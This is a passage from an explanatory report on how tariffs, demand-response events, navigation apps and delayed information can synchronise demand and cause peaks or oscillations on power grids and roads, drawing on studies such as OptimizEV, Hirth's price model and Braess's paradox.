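| Netherlands | Randomised trial with 600 households that paid extra for using more than 5 kW, either always or only from 5 p.m. to 2 a.m. | With the timed charge, use moved to after 2 a.m. and caused more overloads than it relieved |
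| Denmark | Metered load at one residential substation for a week and at industrial sites over about three years | 76% of overloads fell in the cheap night hours |
| Flanders, Belgium | 42,089 smart-meter profiles combined into sample feeders | Feeders with high-power car charging peaked between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. in winter |
| United Kingdom | Charging data from 96 households applied to simulated networks | A new peak formed at about 1 a.m. once 20% of homes had such cars |
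| Utrecht, Netherlands | Public chargers in five local grids, with prices that also depended on transformer load | No new peak, and time spent in congestion fell from 1.6% to 1.3% |

Bailey and colleagues' Alberta experiment gives the clearest evidence that the reward caused the shift, because they assigned it at random. Its overloads, though, happened on "virtual" transformers, which they created by grouping the records of ten cars and assuming a capacity of 12 to 24 kW. The experiment shows that owners synchronise, while the number of overloads depends on the assumed capacity and on putting ten electric cars behind one transformer. The Danish data come from real equipment but cannot show what the load would have been under another tariff. In Utrecht, the charger operator capped the cheapest price bands to avoid a delayed peak, so the good result there does not contradict the other five.

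### The rebound when an event ends

Utilities also run demand-response events on days when the grid is strained, offering customers payments or adjusting devices remotely to reduce demand briefly. The postponed load returns when the event ends.

Suppose 100 air conditioners use 3 kW each and normally run a third of the time, so about 33 are on at any moment and the load is about 100 kW. A utility raises their settings by two degrees from 4 p.m. to 7 p.m. By 7 p.m. every home is warmer than its usual limit, and when the utility restores the old settings, all 100 units start together. The load jumps to 300 kW and stays high until the homes have cooled. If the utility reports only the reduction between 4 and 7 p.m., it will record a success and miss the later peak.

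*Electric Vehicle Aggregation Review* (Nelson, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect in car charging. In one study it cites, charging was discouraged during early summer evenings, and a second peak appeared once the restriction ended. In another, on winter nights in Quebec, forecasting the rebound and scheduling around it reduced the ratio of peak to off-peak load by 21%. The review rates rebound peaks as a high concern for utilities but a low one for car owners, who are unlikely to know that their charging contributes to them.

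The effect on peak demand also depends on how many car owners take part. Hirth summarises a simulation of seven typical feeders in Maryland in which cars paused charging from 5 to 9 p.m. With half of owners enrolled, feeder peaks fell by up to 12%. At high enrolment, the peak moved to 9 p.m., when charging resumed, and on one feeder this raised the cost of upgrading transformers.

### The OptimizEV pilot

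Another approach is to pay owners for flexibility and let software decide when each car charges. Alexeenko and Bitar (2021), in *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging*, report on OptimizEV, a pilot of this approach with 34 owners of plug-in cars in Tompkins County, New York. The owners volunteered in 2019 and joined first-come, first-served.

In the first phase, from January to the end of February 2020, the cars charged at full power as soon as their owners plugged them in. They stayed connected for 11 hours on average but drew power for only two. The researchers added the charging to a typical load profile, scaled to about 60 homes with a peak of 120 kW. On the median weekday the cars raised the peak by 18 kW, or 15%, and on the worst weekday by 47 kW, or 39%.

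The second phase ran for almost 15 months, from March 2020 to May 2021. At each session the owner used a phone app to enter the battery level they wanted and choose from a menu of deadlines, with a lower price for a later deadline. The discount depended on slack, the spare time in a request:

s = d − E/R.

Here d is the number of hours until the deadline, E is the energy requested in kWh, and R is the car's maximum charging power in kW. A car that needs 20 kWh and can charge at up to 5 kW takes at least four hours. If the deadline is ten hours away, it has six hours of slack.

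The discount rose evenly from zero with no slack to a maximum of 4.3 cents per kWh at ten hours. Six hours of slack earned 2.58 cents per kWh, or about 52 cents for the 20 kWh. Unlike programmes in which drivers only report a departure time, the menu gave owners a reason not to report an earlier time than they needed.

Every minute, the software planned the next 24 hours for all the cars under its control. It chose charging rates that minimised the sum, over all minutes, of

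(other load + total charging load)²,

while meeting every deadline. Squaring penalises peaks. A load of 10 kW in one period and 2 kW in the next scores 104, but 6 kW in both scores only 72, although the energy is the same. The software sent each charger its rate for the next minute, measured what the car actually drew, and then planned again.

Owners could opt out at any time, and about 60% of sessions stayed under the software's control. That share was roughly 10% for sessions with less than an hour of slack and about 80% for those with between seven and 18 hours. Most people who opted out therefore had little flexibility to offer. In the controlled sessions, owners let the software delay completion by an average of more than eight hours according to the paper's abstract, and nine hours according to its main text.

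Alexeenko and Bitar compared the second phase with a simulation in which the same cars charged immediately. Immediate charging would have raised the median daily peak by 6%, while OptimizEV left it unchanged. Over the whole phase, total load would have exceeded 140 kW for about 40 hours with immediate charging, compared with 20 minutes under OptimizEV.

They also simulated a time-of-use tariff whose cheap period began at midnight. Every car in a controlled session waited until midnight, if its deadline allowed, then charged at full power. The median load stayed below 120 kW, but on several days in one week of March 2020, the midnight peak was well above the evening peak that immediate charging would have caused.

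The pilot shows that a control system can work in real homes and that some owners will use it for more than a year, but it is weaker evidence of the size of the effect. The time-of-use result assumes that every flexible owner would set a timer for midnight, and the household load was a fixed profile rather than a live measurement. The pandemic also began at the start of the second phase, and owners went from at least three charging sessions a week to about one. The software therefore had less charging to move, though the share of controlled sessions hardly changed. According to the study, early buyers of electric cars may accept smaller payments than other people would, and a utility would have to weigh any savings against the cost of discounts, equipment and administration.

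### Do prices prevent the peak?

The OptimizEV simulation used a tariff that stays the same whatever people do. Most research on hourly prices makes a similar assumption. Of the 38 simulations that Hirth reviewed, 34 fixed wholesale prices before deciding when the cars would charge, so they rely on an open-loop forecast of prices. Fixing prices is reasonable for one car, but millions of cars charging at 3 a.m. would raise the price at that hour and make other hours more attractive.

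In Hirth's own model, batteries respond to the electricity price and also affect it. The model represents 100 German homes on one transformer and assumes that the country has 190,000 such groups. The wholesale price in each hour depends on the residual load R, which is national demand, including battery charging and discharging, minus wind and solar power. In his main version, the price is 0.0018 × R³ euros per megawatt-hour, with R in gigawatts (GW), plus a fixed term for other influences.

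In a simplified case with two hours, suppose the residual load without cars is 30 GW in hour A and 34 GW in hour B, and the country's cars need 10 GWh in total.

| Charging in A and B (GW) | Price in A (€ per MWh) | Price in B (€ per MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 49 | 71 |
| 10 and 0 | 115 | 71 |
| 7 and 3 | 91 | 91 |

If the cars schedule their charging using the prices in the first row, they all charge in hour A, which then becomes the expensive hour. The last row is a fixed point, because the charging plan produces prices at which no owner can save money by moving to the other hour. Hirth calculates this balance directly for each month. He does not model the process in which cars move to the cheaper hour, raise its price and then move again, which can make real-time prices unstable.

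He varies the share of homes with a price-following car up to half. He measures the peak as the average load in the highest 1% of hours, adjusted so that a peak that grows only as fast as total electricity use counts as no change. When half of homes have such a car, the peak rises 260% if prices are fixed and 5% if they respond to demand. The peak exceeds its original level once 5–10% of homes have one under fixed prices, compared with about 35% when prices respond. Under fixed prices, the coincidence factor rises from 0.30 to 0.66.

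Responsive prices spread the load by making the price nearly level across the cheap hours, so cars can charge more slowly for longer. The smaller price differences also give owners less reason to buy electricity for resale, so each car's schedule depends more on its owner's trips and solar panels.

The figure of 260% partly reflects this resale, since Hirth's cars can feed electricity back into the grid. For cars that only charge, the peak rises 119% with fixed prices and falls 6% with responsive ones. The cars add 18% to annual electricity use, and without the adjustment for this extra consumption, the responsive-price peak rises by about a quarter rather than 5%. A transformer has to carry the unadjusted load, so a grid company with little spare capacity should plan for the larger increase.

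### Retailers, fixed tariffs and clusters of cars

Hirth's result depends on the forecasts of retailers, the companies that buy electricity on the wholesale market and sell it to homes. In many countries an auction sets the next day's hourly prices. If retailers expect their customers' cars to charge at 3 a.m., they bid for more electricity for that hour, and its price rises before the chargers set their schedules. Hirth assumes that retailers anticipate the total response correctly, but writes that, according to anecdotal evidence, today's retailers do not.

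If retailers' bids do not account for how chargers respond to prices, the published price stays low and the cars all charge at around 3 a.m. The retailers then have to buy the extra electricity on later markets, at prices that customers on a day-ahead tariff do not see. The local peak would be closer to the one in the fixed-price simulations, at least until retailers learned from their losses.

The feedback also has no effect on a tariff whose cheap period always starts at midnight, because the retailer does not adjust the start time. Hirth's finding therefore does not show that a modelling error caused the timer peaks in Alberta and South Australia, and it does not apply to thermostats that reheat homes on a schedule.

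Even a perfectly anticipated price follows demand across the country, or whatever area shares the market price, rather than the load on one street. If half the homes in a wealthy suburb have price-following cars but few homes elsewhere do, the suburb's charging barely affects the price, and the cars there still charge in the same hours. When Hirth limited participation to a quarter of the country's grids, with half the homes in each taking part, the adjusted peak rose by 78%. With half of the grids, it rose by 42%. If only one grid had such cars, it would behave as if prices were fixed. Alexeenko and Bitar note that electric cars tend to cluster geographically, so such uneven participation is likely in the early years of adoption.

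The increase is also larger in some of Hirth's other tests, reaching 41% with measured household loads from Zurich and 43% in a 2035 scenario with far more wind and solar power. The four earlier simulations with responsive prices show an effect in the same direction, but its size differs. In one, by Lilienkamp and colleagues, the national charging peak was 75% higher with fixed prices than with responsive ones, yet up to 7.8 GW of charging still had to move to protect local transformers. Hirth's work had not been peer reviewed when he released it, and he planned to publish the code only once a journal accepted the paper. Whatever the exact figure, he is right that a simulation with millions of cars and fixed prices leaves out a price response that would reduce the peak.

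### Ways to restore the spread

A utility can give groups of customers different cheap periods. In a second South Australian simulation by Wu and colleagues, with an electric car in every home and all owners on the same night tariff, 34 of 56 transformers were overloaded, compared with five on a flat tariff. Staggered start times avoided the overloads. The method needs no live communication, but each street must have a mix of groups, because staggering does not lower a transformer's peak load if all the homes it supplies have the same cheap period.

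A random start delay built into the device achieves a similar spread. Britain's 2021 regulations on smart charge points require one, and according to Utility Dive, the heat pumps in Cornell's graduate housing use one to avoid surges. How much a delay helps depends on its length relative to the charging time. Suppose 60 cars each charge at 7 kW for two hours. If they start at random within ten minutes, all 60 charge together for most of that time and the peak is still 420 kW, but the load rises more gradually, which gives power stations and grid controls time to react. If the starts are spread over six hours, about 20 cars charge at once and the load is near 140 kW.

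Simulations that spread start times randomly over a wider window give mixed results. Hirth lists a study of ten US feeders in which cars that all started charging when the cheap period began raised the peak by 20%, while random starts lowered it by 5%. In a German study of a rural feeder where 30% of homes had electric cars and heat pumps, random starts still overloaded the transformer, bringing it to 112% of its rating, compared with 253% under schedules that followed prices.

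Capacity limits restrict peak power, which determines how large a transformer needs to be. In a simulation of 50 homes with a 120 kW transformer, about eight cars overloaded the transformer under ordinary network charges. A capacity subscription, in which each home pays for a maximum level of power, prevented this. A higher price for high power use is less certain to work than a firm limit. In the Dutch trial of 600 households, the permanent charge for using more than 5 kW had no effect on the combined load of groups of homes. When the street has spare capacity, limits needlessly reduce how much cheap wind and solar power cars use.

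Adding another price signal can synchronise demand again. Winzer and Hensler-Ludwig simulated 300 Swiss homes with a tariff that followed the forecast load on the grid, so electricity was cheap when demand was expected to be low. With the number of cars and heat pumps they assumed for 2050, the peak was more than twice as high as under a flat tariff.

Direct control, as in OptimizEV, can respond to the actual load on a street and to each driver's deadline. In the Alberta experiment, managed charging halved the overloads, while the off-peak reward more than doubled them. Direct control is the only one of these methods with evidence of success from a randomised experiment, though the transformers were virtual. But it needs the most equipment, as well as enough willing owners and a reliable connection to every charger. Nelson and colleagues add that connected chargers are open to cyberattack,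 although they consider a serious effect on the whole US grid very unlikely at current numbers.

Rescheduling is harder for heating on a very cold morning, when most homes need heat at the same time. Zhang mainly recommends better insulation, which lowers the peak regardless of when the thermostats switch on.

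## Oscillation caused by late information and competing systems

An operator that steers traffic or electricity demand must keep making corrections as conditions change through the day. Each correction relies on a measurement that is somewhat old. Phones report a jam only after cars have slowed down, the software averages many reports, and a diverted driver needs several more minutes to reach the other road. By then, the jam may have changed, making the correction too large or too small.

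### How delay turns a correction into a swing

Suppose an app tries to keep two roads in balance. Let x be the number of excess cars on the main road, so a negative x means too many cars on the back road. At each step, the app moves a share k of the imbalance measured d steps earlier:

next x = present x − k × (x from d steps ago).

The table shows what happens with k = 0.8 when 100 excess cars appear at step 0 on roads that were previously in balance.

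| Step | Imbalance, no delay | Imbalance, two-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | −60 |
| 5 | 0 | −140 |
| 6 | 0 | −156 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 215 |
| 15 | 0 | −320 |

Without delay, the imbalance is almost gone after two steps. With the delay, the first correction takes effect at step 3 and leaves only 20 excess cars. But the app is still using the 100 cars measured at step 1, so it moves another 80, and 80 more at the next step. The back road is now overloaded, and the app takes two steps to detect that too. Each swing is about 40% larger than the one before.

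The imbalance dies out if k is above zero and below a limit that depends on the delay:

k < 2 × sin(π / (4d + 2)).

The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with two, 0.28 with five and 0.15 with ten. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the largest safe correction. The car park with the strong response had k = 2.2 and no delay, and its errors grew by a fifth each day.

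The value of k depends on both the engineers' settings and the number of people who follow the advice. Suppose an app's messages move 25 cars for every 100 in the imbalance, with a two-step delay. If the number of users triples and the software stays the same, the messages move 75 cars for every 100, k rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and traffic starts to swing between the roads.

The rule assumes a constant delay and a response proportional to the imbalance. On real roads, a swing stops growing when there are no more drivers to divert, and may then continue at a steady size. Traffic between the roads balances out on average over a full swing, so an operator who checks only daily averages can miss the problem.

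### Waiting times on a display board

A display that updates infrequently has a similar effect. For example, two rides in a theme park might each take 20 visitors a minute, while 40 visitors a minute arrive and join the queue with the shorter displayed wait. Ride A has 200 people queuing, a 10-minute wait, and ride B has 240, a 12-minute wait. The display updates every 15 minutes.

For the next 15 minutes everyone joins A, and its queue grows to 500 people. B runs out of visitors after 12 minutes and stands idle for three. The board then shows 25 minutes for A and none for B, so everyone joins B. After another 15 minutes, A has 200 people again and B has 300, and the cycle repeats. A visitor who joins A just before an update expects to wait 10 minutes but waits 25, while B has no queue.

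The average wait rises only from 11 minutes to 12.5, so a park that tracks the average would see little wrong. If the board updated every minute, the queues would stay within about a minute of each other. If instead half the visitors ignored the board and split evenly between the rides, the queues would swing half as far and neither ride would stand idle.

### Drivers who all receive the same news

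Ben-Akiva, de Palma and Kaysi (1991), in *Dynamic network models and driver information systems*, added drivers' use of information to a model of route and departure-time choice because better information could do harm as well as good. They left the size of those effects to further research. Wahle, Bazzan and colleagues (2000), in *Decision dynamics in a traffic scenario*, simulated a very simple route choice with live traffic information and found that the information could destabilise traffic and reduce overall performance.

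Both works rely on models of drivers. Helbing, Schönhof and Kern (2002), in *Volatile Decision Dynamics*, tested real people in a laboratory, extending earlier experiments by Schreckenberg, Selten and colleagues. Nine players repeatedly chose between two options representing roads. When n players chose the same road, each earned 34 − 4n points on road 1 or 28 − 6n points on road 2. With six players on road 1 and three on road 2, everyone earned 10, and a player who switched alone would have earned 4 on road 2 or 6 on road 1. This split is a user equilibrium, a pattern in which nobody can do better by changing route alone. The players did not know the formulas, or even that crowding reduced the points they earned.

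The researchers changed the information every 500 rounds. When players learned only their own payoff, they switched often. Showing them the payoffs on both roads, much as radio traffic news does, reduced the switching and raised earnings. Telling each player what they would have earned if one more person had chosen the other road raised average payoffs by three times as much as the radio-style news did. The lowest earner in that phase earned more than the highest earner in the first.

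Even then, players did not stay at the equilibrium. Quiet periods usually ended when one player switched, apparently hoping for an above-average payoff. The others responded to the change, and too many of them moved at once. The quiet periods grew longer with practice, but in one session this became visible only after about 800 rounds, equivalent to more than three years of weekday commutes. Helbing and colleagues expect larger groups to need even longer.

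These results show that people overreact even when the news is only one round old. They do not support withholding information, since players did better with more of it. But a game with nine players choosing on a screen is weak evidence of how large such swings would be on a city's roads, where habit and different departure times also affect what drivers do.

### When an unused road drops out of the data

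Information can also become outdated because people have acted on it. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (Storch, Schröder and Timme, 2020) simulates 1,000 commuters with two routes to work. One route always takes the same time, while the other is fast when empty but slows sharply as it fills. App users share their travel times, so the app receives no new data about a route that none of them takes.

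If the variable route has too little capacity for all the app's users, the following cycle can develop:

1. The route is nearly empty, but the app still reports the slow times from the last jam, so users avoid it.
2. One user tries it by chance, and the app lowers its estimate. Another user does the same the next day, and the estimate falls below the time on the fixed route.
3. About 70% of app users switch to the route on the following day and jam it.
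4. The app raises its estimate, everyone leaves, and the old slow time remains on record.

The cycle repeats every few hundred simulated days. Commuters without the app may also experience the jam and learn to avoid the route, so its capacity goes unused. If the variable route has enough room for the app's users, they can instead fill it and push other commuters onto the fixed route. The app did not reduce the average travel time of the whole population in any of the simulations.

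The network makes an improvement unlikely. Well-informed drivers keep joining the variable route until it takes as long as the fixed one, so even perfect information would leave everyone with the fixed time. The delay formula also exaggerates the jams because it raises the ratio of traffic to capacity to the fourth power. In the example above, the switching users alone amount to 2.45 times the capacity, so their trip takes 36 times as long as the fixed route. The simulation therefore shows how shared data can leave a good road empty, but finding out whether navigation apps slow real cities down requires field data.

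### Real-time electricity prices

Hirth calculated balanced electricity prices but did not model how a market reaches them. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models that process mathematically. In the model, the grid operator assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one. It sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit at that level of demand, and households adjust their use to the price. The operator then sets the next price from the new demand. The intervals are five minutes long in most of the United States.

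A high price reduces demand, so the next price is low, which raises demand again. Whether these swings fade depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in use when the price changes by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the same measure for production. Near the balanced price, each deviation is approximately

next price deviation = −(demand elasticity / supply elasticity) × present price deviation.

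Suppose the supply elasticity is 0.5 and the demand elasticity is 0.2. If the price is 10% above balance, demand falls by 2%, which brings the next price to 4% below balance and the one after that to 1.6% above. If automated devices raise the demand elasticity to 0.6, the deviations grow instead, to +10%, −12%, +14.4% and so on. This is the delay rule with k equal to 1 plus the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity, so the swings die out only if that ratio is below 1.

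Roozbehani and colleagues prove that prices settle if the ratio is below 1 at every price, but prices can also settle when this condition is not met. In one of their examples, part of the demand does not respond to price, and the market settles even though the ordinary ratio reaches 2 at some prices. They also derive an upper limit on volatility for a stable market exposed to random changes in demand. The limit is proportional to 1/(1 − ratio), so it is five times as high at a ratio of 0.9 as at 0.5.

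Stability also depends on how much of the demand responds to live prices. If only a tenth does, with an elasticity of 0.6, the elasticity of total demand is about 0.06 and the ratio in the example falls to 0.12. Roozbehani and colleagues conclude that a small group of participants will not severely destabilise the system, but that concern is warranted when much of the population participates.

The model leaves out limits on power lines and generators. Its demand also depends only on the current price, but a car that skips an expensive interval still has to charge later, as the rebound peaks showed. The underlying problem is that the operator knows the cost of supply but not how households will respond. If chargers submitted in advance how much they would buy at each price, the operator could calculate the price that balances supply and demand before publishing it, but households would have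 to share more information about their plans.

### Several operators correcting the same imbalance

When several operators act at once on the same measurement, the delay rule applies to the sum of their k values. Suppose three apps each try to remove 80% of an imbalance of 100 cars (k = 0.8). One app alone would reduce the imbalance to 20 cars and then to 4. Together they move 240 cars in the first step, so the imbalance goes from 100 to −140, then to 196 and −274. With a two-step delay, each app's k would have to stay below about 0.2.

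Taking turns solves the problem if each app has fresh data, because the second app then acts on the 20 cars that the first left behind. If the data are two steps old, taking turns produces the same growing swing as in the first table.

Retraining works in the same way. In the earlier example of two navigation firms, each with a feedback coefficient of −0.6, one firm can stop the errors from growing without its rival's agreement. Suppose it moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest outcome, while its rival keeps adopting the latest outcome in full. If both forecasts start with an error of 10, the rival's next errors are −12, 7.8, −6.7 and 5.0, and both forecasts eventually settle. The first firm does, however, have to recognise that the rival's retraining contributes to the errors in its own data.

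When the operators are learning algorithms, the swings can become irregular. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) simulated Q-learners travelling through a network. Q-learners are programs that keep a score for each action, update it after each result and usually choose the action with the highest score. The network has an upper route, a lower route and a shortcut that combines the busiest parts of both. The shortcut always looks best to each learner, but the trip takes 2 units of time if they all use it, compared with 1.5 if half take the upper route and half the lower one.

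Carissimo and colleagues describe the learners' behaviour in this network as chaotic. Yet the learners' average trip was shorter than at the user equilibrium, because they kept leaving the shortcut. Instability can therefore make travellers better off on average when the stable pattern is bad, although individual trips are less predictable.

### What damping costs

The simplest remedy is damping, which means correcting only a small part of each measured imbalance. The table shows the results of applying the delay rule, with a two-step delay, to the same initial 100 cars.

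| k | Steps until the imbalance stays below 10 cars | Largest overshoot (cars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 75 |
| 0.8 | never | keeps growing |

If a step lasts five minutes, the most cautious setting takes 95 minutes, by which time the rush hour may be over. A k of 0.2 takes 40 minutes and barely overshoots. An operator who doesn't know the exact delay or number of users would need a lower k to be safe, and drivers would spend longer in the original jam.

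Averaging past data also has limits as a way to damp oscillation. In the car park example, averaging two outcomes was enough to make the forecasts settle, but the drivers' response was linear. Roozbehani and colleagues modelled a market with curved supply and demand, in which the grid operator forecast demand from several past intervals. In their simulations, this method calmed small disturbances up to an elasticity ratio of about 3, but above 1.05 it could not make the market settle from every starting point.

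The app can correct the imbalance faster if it keeps count of the corrections that have not yet appeared in the data. At step 3 in the first table, it measures 100 excess cars but has already moved 80, so it should act on only 20. The imbalance then falls from 100 to 20 and then 4, as it would without delay, but two steps later. This closed-loop forecast depends on knowing how many drivers follow the advice. If only half do, 60 excess cars remain at step 3 instead of the predicted 20. Two steps later there are still about 50, because the app keeps subtracting diversions that never happened.

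### Individual and randomised advice

If everyone receives the same message, the operator cannot control how many people respond. Helbing and colleagues therefore gave players individual recommendations. They calculated how many had to switch to restore the equilibrium, asked that many to do so and told the rest to stay. With payoffs that kept changing, players overreacted less to these recommendations than to any other form of information. They conclude that such recommendations can cut the losses from unstable choices by a factor of three or more.

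The calculation has to allow for people who ignore the advice. In most of the experiments, about 92% of players who were told to stay did so. Suppose 800 drivers are on the main road and 200 on the back road, and 100 more should use the back road. If half of those asked to move comply, and 8% of those told to stay move anyway, the operator should ask 124 main-road drivers to switch. About 62 of them will switch, as will about 54 main-road drivers who were told to stay, and about 16 drivers will leave the back road, for a net gain of 100. Compliance changes over time, so Helbing and colleagues suggest updating the estimate each round, giving the latest result a weight of about 10%.

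Players were less willing to follow advice to move than advice to stay, and compliance fell when the advice became unreliable. Random errors did more harm than constant errors of the same size, because players could compensate for constant ones. Players who switched earned less on average than those who stayed, although following advice generally earned players more than refusing it. When the researchers charged for recommendations, few players bought them, the advice became less reliable and the whole group did worse.

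A simpler method is to choose at random. If an app sends each of 1,000 drivers to the back road with a probability of 10%, usually between 90 and 110 will go. The app does not need a record of who moved yesterday, and random choices prevent all its users from switching together. But two people with the same trip can get different advice, and one of them may have a slower journey. In the original two-road example, if 200 drivers take the back road, their trip takes 40 minutes while the others take 36.

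Rotation makes this fairer. If each driver takes the slower road one day in five, everyone averages 36.8 minutes, compared with 40 when all of them used the main road. Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design*, propose that nobody should have a systematic advantage, but that drivers could trade turns. A driver in a hurry would pay for a place on the faster road, and the money would go to someone who gave one up. The proposal is untested, and it could undo the fairness of rotation, because people with little money might sell their turns so often that they nearly always travel slowly.

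An operator may send some drivers onto slower routes to reduce total travel time. Helbing and colleagues expect these drivers to notice that following the advice is not in their interest and to stop doing so, unless tolls or other payments change what is best for each driver.

### Steering learners by recommendation

Carissimo and colleagues looked for a way to steer learners without payments. In their simulation, a recommender shows each Q-learner a signal before every trip, and the learner keeps separate route scores for each signal. A learner might score the upper route highest after a blue signal and the shortcut highest after a red one. The recommender has access to all the scores, so it shows blue to send that learner along the upper route. It has to keep varying the signals because the scores change after every trip and a signal that never changes has no effect on what the learners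 do.

The researchers tested between 100 and 900 learners over 10,000 steps and repeated each setting 40 times. With three signals, the recommender did about as well as no recommendations. With 93 signals, the learners came very close to the best average trip of 1.5. Random signals gave the worst results, and with three of them the learners ended up at the equilibrium where everyone takes the shortcut. Randomness helps when it determines how many people take each route, but here it gave the learners no useful information.

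The method works because the learners are imperfect. Carissimo and colleagues cite a proof that, when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, recommendations cannot move fully rational drivers away from the user equilibrium. They describe their method as "tricking" the learners into underrating the shortcut. A recommender with a different target could use the same method to make trips worse.

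The main experiments also assume that the recommender knows every learner's scores, which the researchers call unrealistic. They say the model does not apply directly to people. To use the method in self-driving cars, manufacturers would have to open their programs to a common recommender and trust its target.

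## Navigation apps and the roads they share

A closed-loop forecast would stop the app from sending all 1,000 drivers to the back road, but the operator would still have to decide how to divide the traffic between the two roads from the suburb to the city.

### User equilibrium and system optimum

If every driver knows both travel times, drivers keep moving to the faster road until the two times are equal:

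20 + N/50 = 30 + M/20, where N + M = 1,000.

This happens when about 857 cars take the main road and 143 take the back road, and every trip then takes 37.1 minutes. The split is a user equilibrium, because a driver who switched roads alone would save no time. The British transport researcher John Wardrop set out this condition in 1952, and engineers call it Wardrop's first principle.

His second principle describes the system optimum, the split with the lowest total travel time. Finding it means counting the delay each driver causes as well as the delay each one suffers. At the equilibrium, one more car on the main road adds 1.2 seconds to 857 trips, or 17.1 minutes in total. One more car on the back road adds 3 seconds to 143 trips, or 7.1 minutes. A driver who moves from the main road to the back road therefore loses almost nothing and saves the others about ten minutes in total. Each further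 move saves less, and total travel time stops falling when about 786 cars remain on the main road.

| | Cars on main road | Main road (minutes) | Back road (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the main road | 1,000 | 40 | 30 (empty) | 40 |
| User equilibrium | 857 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| System optimum | 786 | 35.7 | 40.7 | 36.8 |

At the system optimum, where total travel time is lowest, 214 drivers travel five minutes longer than the rest. A main-road toll equal to what drivers would pay to save five minutes would stop those 214 from switching to that road.

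The table also shows that coordination adds little on these roads. Moving from the original jam to the user equilibrium saves the average driver almost three minutes, and the system optimum saves only another 21 seconds. An app that gave every driver an accurate forecast would achieve most of the possible improvement without sending anyone down a slower road.

### The price of anarchy and Braess's paradox

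The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. On the two roads it is 37.14 / 36.79, or 1.01, so individual choice adds about 1% to total travel time. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio cannot exceed 4/3 on any network where delay rises linearly with traffic. If delay rises with the fourth power of traffic, as in the simulation by Storch and colleagues, the limit is about 2.15. These limits are worst cases, and the ratio in a real city may be far lower.

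The ratio can be high where a shortcut attracts too many drivers. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can lengthen everyone's trip, a result now known as Braess's paradox. Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a city by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow bridge, which takes N/50 minutes to cross when N cars use it, and a wide road, which always takes 21 minutes. The bridge comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one. Drivers split evenly, so 500 cars use each bridge and each trip takes 10 + 21 = 31 minutes.

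The city then builds a very short link that lets drivers cross both bridges and avoid both wide roads. The first drivers to try it need only 20 minutes. Others follow until all 1,000 cars are crossing both bridges, and the trip takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. No driver can save time by changing route alone, because one bridge and one wide road now take 41 minutes. The network in which Carissimo and colleagues simulated Q-learners has the same shape. Its price of anarchy is 2 / 1.5, the highest possible when the delay on each road is a straight-line function of its traffic. An app could have the same effect as the new link, without any construction, by showing thousands of drivers a street that only a few of them knew.

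An operator can get most of the benefit of the system optimum without reaching it. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González examined a central routing scheme that gave varying weight to the social good, and found that a moderate weight was enough to save significant travel time. In the two-road example, if drivers counted half of the delay they cause to others, about 810 would take the main road, achieving nearly nine-tenths of the saving between the equilibrium and the optimum. Moving 20 drivers from the main road, 2% of the total, would achieve almost half of it. The first moves help most because they relieve the road where each car causes the most delay.

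### How apps forecast travel times and choose routes

A navigation app represents a city as a network of road segments, each with an estimated travel time. Waze, Google Maps and similar tools combine their users' locations with other traffic data to search for the fastest route at that moment, according to urbanNext. Google Maps uses both current and historical traffic, according to *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021). The historical data matter because a driver may reach the last part of a route half an hour after setting off, so the software has to estimate how fast cars will be moving there by then. It adds up the estimates along each possible route and recommends the route with the lowest total.

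The app plans each trip separately. The algorithms are trade secrets, but Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, assume that the apps optimise individual requests because the firms cannot make drivers comply or forecast whether they will. Two people who request the same trip at the same minute will usually get the same route. The next 500 people will too, unless the app allows for the cars it has already sent or receives new data on traffic speeds.

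Historical speeds partly make up for this omission. If an app diverts 200 cars along a street every Tuesday at 8 a.m., the Tuesday records already include the resulting delay. The forecast is most likely to fail on an unusual day, such as after a crash on the highway. The app then sends drivers to side streets whose recorded speeds come from days when hardly anyone used them. Live data can correct the error only after the streets have begun to fill, and a late correction can start the oscillations that occur when many drivers act on old information.

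### Simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome

Cornacchia and his co-authors simulated what happens as more drivers follow a navigation app. The revised version of their 2024 study covers morning traffic in three Italian cities and six routing services: Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox, and TomTom's fastest, shortest and eco-routing options.

The researchers estimated trips between areas of each city from the GPS records of private cars. They then raised the share of drivers who followed a navigation service from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and ran each setting ten times with different drivers following the service. To imitate the other drivers' imperfect knowledge, the software multiplied the travel time of each road segment by a random number between 1 and 5 before looking for their fastest route.

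The study measures route diversity by counting the road segments that at least one vehicle uses. When fewer than about 25–50% of drivers followed an app, diversity rose by at most about 1%. At higher adoption it fell in every city, as drivers with similar trips received similar routes. Carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions followed a less uniform pattern.

| City | Fall in route diversity at full adoption | Adoption rate with the lowest emissions in heavy traffic | Share of emissions on major roads, from no adoption to full adoption |
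|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 70–80% | 18% to 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 100% for Google Maps and TomTom, 60–70% for Mapbox and Bing Maps | 10% to 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% | From 20% for Bing Maps to 70% for TomTom's eco-routing | 26% to 34% |

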